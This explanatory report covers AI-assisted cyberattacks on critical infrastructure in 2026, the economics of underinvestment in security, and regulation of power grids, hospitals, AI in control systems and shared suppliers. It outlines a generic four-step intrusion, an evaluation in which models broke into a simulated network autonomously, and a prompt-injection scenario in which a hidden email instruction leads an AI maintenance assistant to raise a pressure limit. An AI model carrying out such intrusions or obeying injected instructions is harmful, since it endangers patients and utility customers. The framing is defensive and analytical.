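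## AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure

In autumn 2026, attackers began using AI agents on a large scale against governments and companies. Some of these agents ran on models that anyone can download. AI developers influence how capable the attackers' tools are, but the operators of hospitals, power grids and other critical systems largely determine how easy those systems are to break into.

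### The autumn attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents run hacking tools and decide what to try next. Developers originally built these programs for authorised security tests. Attackers reportedly used the best known, Artex, to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

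By November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous incidents", including some at critical infrastructure organisations, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October.

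The FBI counts government and law enforcement as critical infrastructure, so its warning covers the theft of a police database as well as an attack on a power station. The FBI named no victims or culprits. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that officials blamed technical faults for most of the recent outages at American agencies. The warnings are good evidence that attackers reached important organisations, but not that they cut off electricity, water or medical care.

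Japan's privacy regulator published more precise figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* counts companies' reports of personal data breaches caused by unauthorised access:

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July and August | 447 | 7.2 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

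The daily rate of breaches in early October was about nine times the spring rate and five times September's. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) says attackers probably used AI in many of these breaches. The regulator does not record AI use, however, so the figures cannot show AI's share of the increase.

The regulator also counts reports rather than attacks, so a single break-in at a company that handles data for others may be counted several times if the company and its clients all report it. The figures are provisional, and they leave out reports that banks and telecommunications companies make through other authorities. They also measure lost data rather than lost services. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) says that Kyushu University and its hospital were among the organisations that announced possible breaches in late October.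 A leak of patients' records is serious, but an attack that stops a hospital from treating patients is much more dangerous.

### How ordinary security stops an AI attacker

The NCSC found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, because the AI tools exploited familiar weaknesses. The tools found those weaknesses faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

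A typical attack might have four steps. The AI tool finds a forgotten login page for suppliers, gets in with a leaked password, finds an administrator's key in a file, and uses the key to reach the backup servers. A second login check, such as a code on a phone, would stop the attack at the second step. A key that expired after an hour would probably be useless by the third step, and a separate network for backups would block the fourth. The FBI therefore advises organisations to start with weaknesses that lead to critical systems, even if each one looks minor. It also recommends that systems cut off suspected intruders automatically, because staff may respond too slowly.

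Poor security used to be less risky because attacks took skilled labour. Suppose an attempt on a small hospital costs a criminal $2,000 and succeeds one time in 50 (invented figures). Each success costs $100,000 on average, so a hospital that would pay a $50,000 ransom is not worth attacking. If AI lowers the cost of an attempt to $20, each success costs $1,000. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, made a similar point about weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

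The British finding may become less reassuring. It covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier than current ones, which generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Keeping systems up to date is also becoming more work, since large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help in every completed run, though their safeguards were off and nobody was actively defending the network.

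### Why operators spend too little

The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed (NCSC, *Cyber chief*). Critical infrastructure organisations need to invest "a great deal more", according to Woollacott's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026).

An operator can underspend on protection even if it understands the danger. Suppose a one-day power cut costs an electricity company $3 million in repairs and lost sales, and costs its customers $100 million. For $200,000 a year, the company could reduce the annual chance of a power cut like this from 2 to 1 percent. This would save the company an average of $30,000 a year and its customers $1 million. The precaution is worth its price to society, but the company would lose money on it, so it is unlikely to take it unless somebody requires it or helps to pay.

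This externality would lead even a monopoly to underspend, and an operator with rivals may also fear having to charge more than they do.

### Electricity

Operators of large American power stations and high-voltage lines must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards. They must identify the computers that matter most to the grid, restrict access to them, and plan for attacks and recovery. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit funded through electricity bills, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

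Regional bodies audit the most important operators about every three years. FERC staff conduct their own audits and have published lessons from the 2026 audits. The maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2019, NERC fined a company $10 million for 127 violations. NERC did not name the company, but reporters identified it as Duke Energy.

Customers usually pay for compliance. A monopoly grid company can add the cost to its bills if its regulator agrees. Power stations that compete to sell electricity cannot automatically pass the cost on, but the standards bind their competitors too, so a careful company is at less of a disadvantage. Regulation can also distort what companies buy. Many regulators let a grid company earn a profit on new equipment but only recover its spending on staff, so buying a new security system is more attractive than hiring someone to monitor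 the existing one.

The standards were not designed for the speed of AI-assisted attacks. For the more important systems, an operator has up to 35 days to assess a new security fix, then another 35 to install it or plan another way to manage the risk. Engineers need some of this time, because a faulty update could itself cause a power cut. But Epoch AI's test with the Firefox browser showed that AI can already turn some published fixes into working attacks within days.

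Smaller power stations face lighter requirements, and the standards mostly exclude the local lines that supply homes. Attackers can do harm by hitting many small sites at once. In December 2025, attackers hit about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, found remote logins without multi-factor authentication and control equipment with default passwords. The electricity kept flowing, but grid operators lost contact with the wind and solar sites.

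### Hospitals

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires American hospitals to assess risks to electronic patient records, control access, keep backups and prepare for emergencies. The Department of Health and Human Services can impose penalties of up to about $2 million a year for repeats of the same violation, and can also negotiate settlements. Montefiore Medical Center in New York paid $4.75 million in 2024 after an employee stole data on more than 12,000 patients.

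Audits are much weaker in health care than in the electricity sector. In 2024, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that the department's audits had covered only 8 of 180 requirements in the health privacy rules, and none of the Security Rule's technical safeguards. The Security Rule also focuses on records, although a long shutdown may put patients in more danger than a data breach. In January 2025, the department proposed requiring multi-factor login and plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours. It estimated a first-year cost of about $9 billion, and hospital groups objected.

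Hospitals pay for most of their security themselves. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, sets the prices it pays, so hospitals cannot raise them to fund better defences. Security therefore competes with nurses and equipment for money. New York State, which addressed this more directly than most, adopted its own hospital security rules in 2024 and set aside $500 million to help health facilities upgrade their technology.

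A hospital that underspends on cybersecurity also endangers patients at other hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) examined two emergency departments in San Diego after a ransomware attack on a neighbouring hospital group. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35 percent, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. The two departments had not been hacked, so better security of their own would not have helped.

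McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) estimated in *Hacked to Pieces?* that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. These attacks predate current AI tools.

### AI inside control systems

Operators can also create dangers by installing AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. A water company might use AI to run its pumps when electricity is cheap, and then employ fewer people at night. The savings go to the company and perhaps its customers, but a serious mistake could leave a town without water.

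Google's data centres are an example of how to limit this danger. Gamble and Gao (2018) describe the company's AI cooling system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the AI proposes new settings. The ordinary control system then checks these against limits that engineers chose, and staff can turn the AI off at any time. Even with these restrictions, the AI reduced the energy used for cooling by about 30 percent on average.

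In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries, including the NCSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advised operators to:

- use AI only where its benefits justify the added risk and complexity
- send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back into the control system
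- keep people responsible for safety decisions, and preserve their ability to run the equipment manually
- ask suppliers where their products contain AI and whether the operator can turn it off

The agencies thought large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. Their guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act will make some similar precautions compulsory, but not before December 2027.

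AI connected to infrastructure also gives attackers more ways in, according to an NCSC assessment of threats up to 2027. An attacker could hide an instruction in a supplier's email, and an AI maintenance assistant that reads it might then raise a pressure limit. The FBI advised in December 2026 that any internal system that reads untrusted material should need human approval to change settings. In October 2026, American agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

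There is little public evidence of AI failures inside power or water control systems, perhaps because operators still use AI cautiously or do not disclose its mistakes. AI failures in hospitals are better documented. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool, but at the one they studied, it missed 67 percent of sepsis patients while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

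### Many operators, one supplier

A hospital can check a tool like Epic's on its own patients, but it has little control over a supplier's security. In November 2026, an attack on KARTE, a Japanese cloud service for customer data, led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). Providers of such services accounted for 52 of the 237 breaches that a private survey counted that month, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer.

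Dependence on one supplier has already allowed a single cyberattack to disrupt health care across the United States. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which handled payments and insurance claims for much of the country. They got in through a remote login without multi-factor authentication, an ordinary precaution that could have protected the hospitals relying on the company. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74 percent of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care.

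A shared supplier can also fail without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. A power company that relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 would have lost access to it for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of the American export controls, even though the power company's and Anthropic's systems both worked.

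Using one large supplier is still often sensible for an individual operator. A small hospital probably cannot protect its own servers as well as a major cloud company. But if many hospitals choose the same supplier, they may all fail at once and be unable to take one another's patients. Each hospital has little reason to pay for a less convenient alternative to prevent that.

Financial regulators have gone further in treating this as a shared problem. Under an EU law on digital resilience in finance, European authorities directly supervise technology suppliers whose failure could disrupt many banks. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can fine a supplier up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it fails to cooperate, for up to six months.

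Hospitals and power companies can also prepare to work without a supplier by keeping manual procedures and practising them, but this takes staff time, which they often installed the AI to save.
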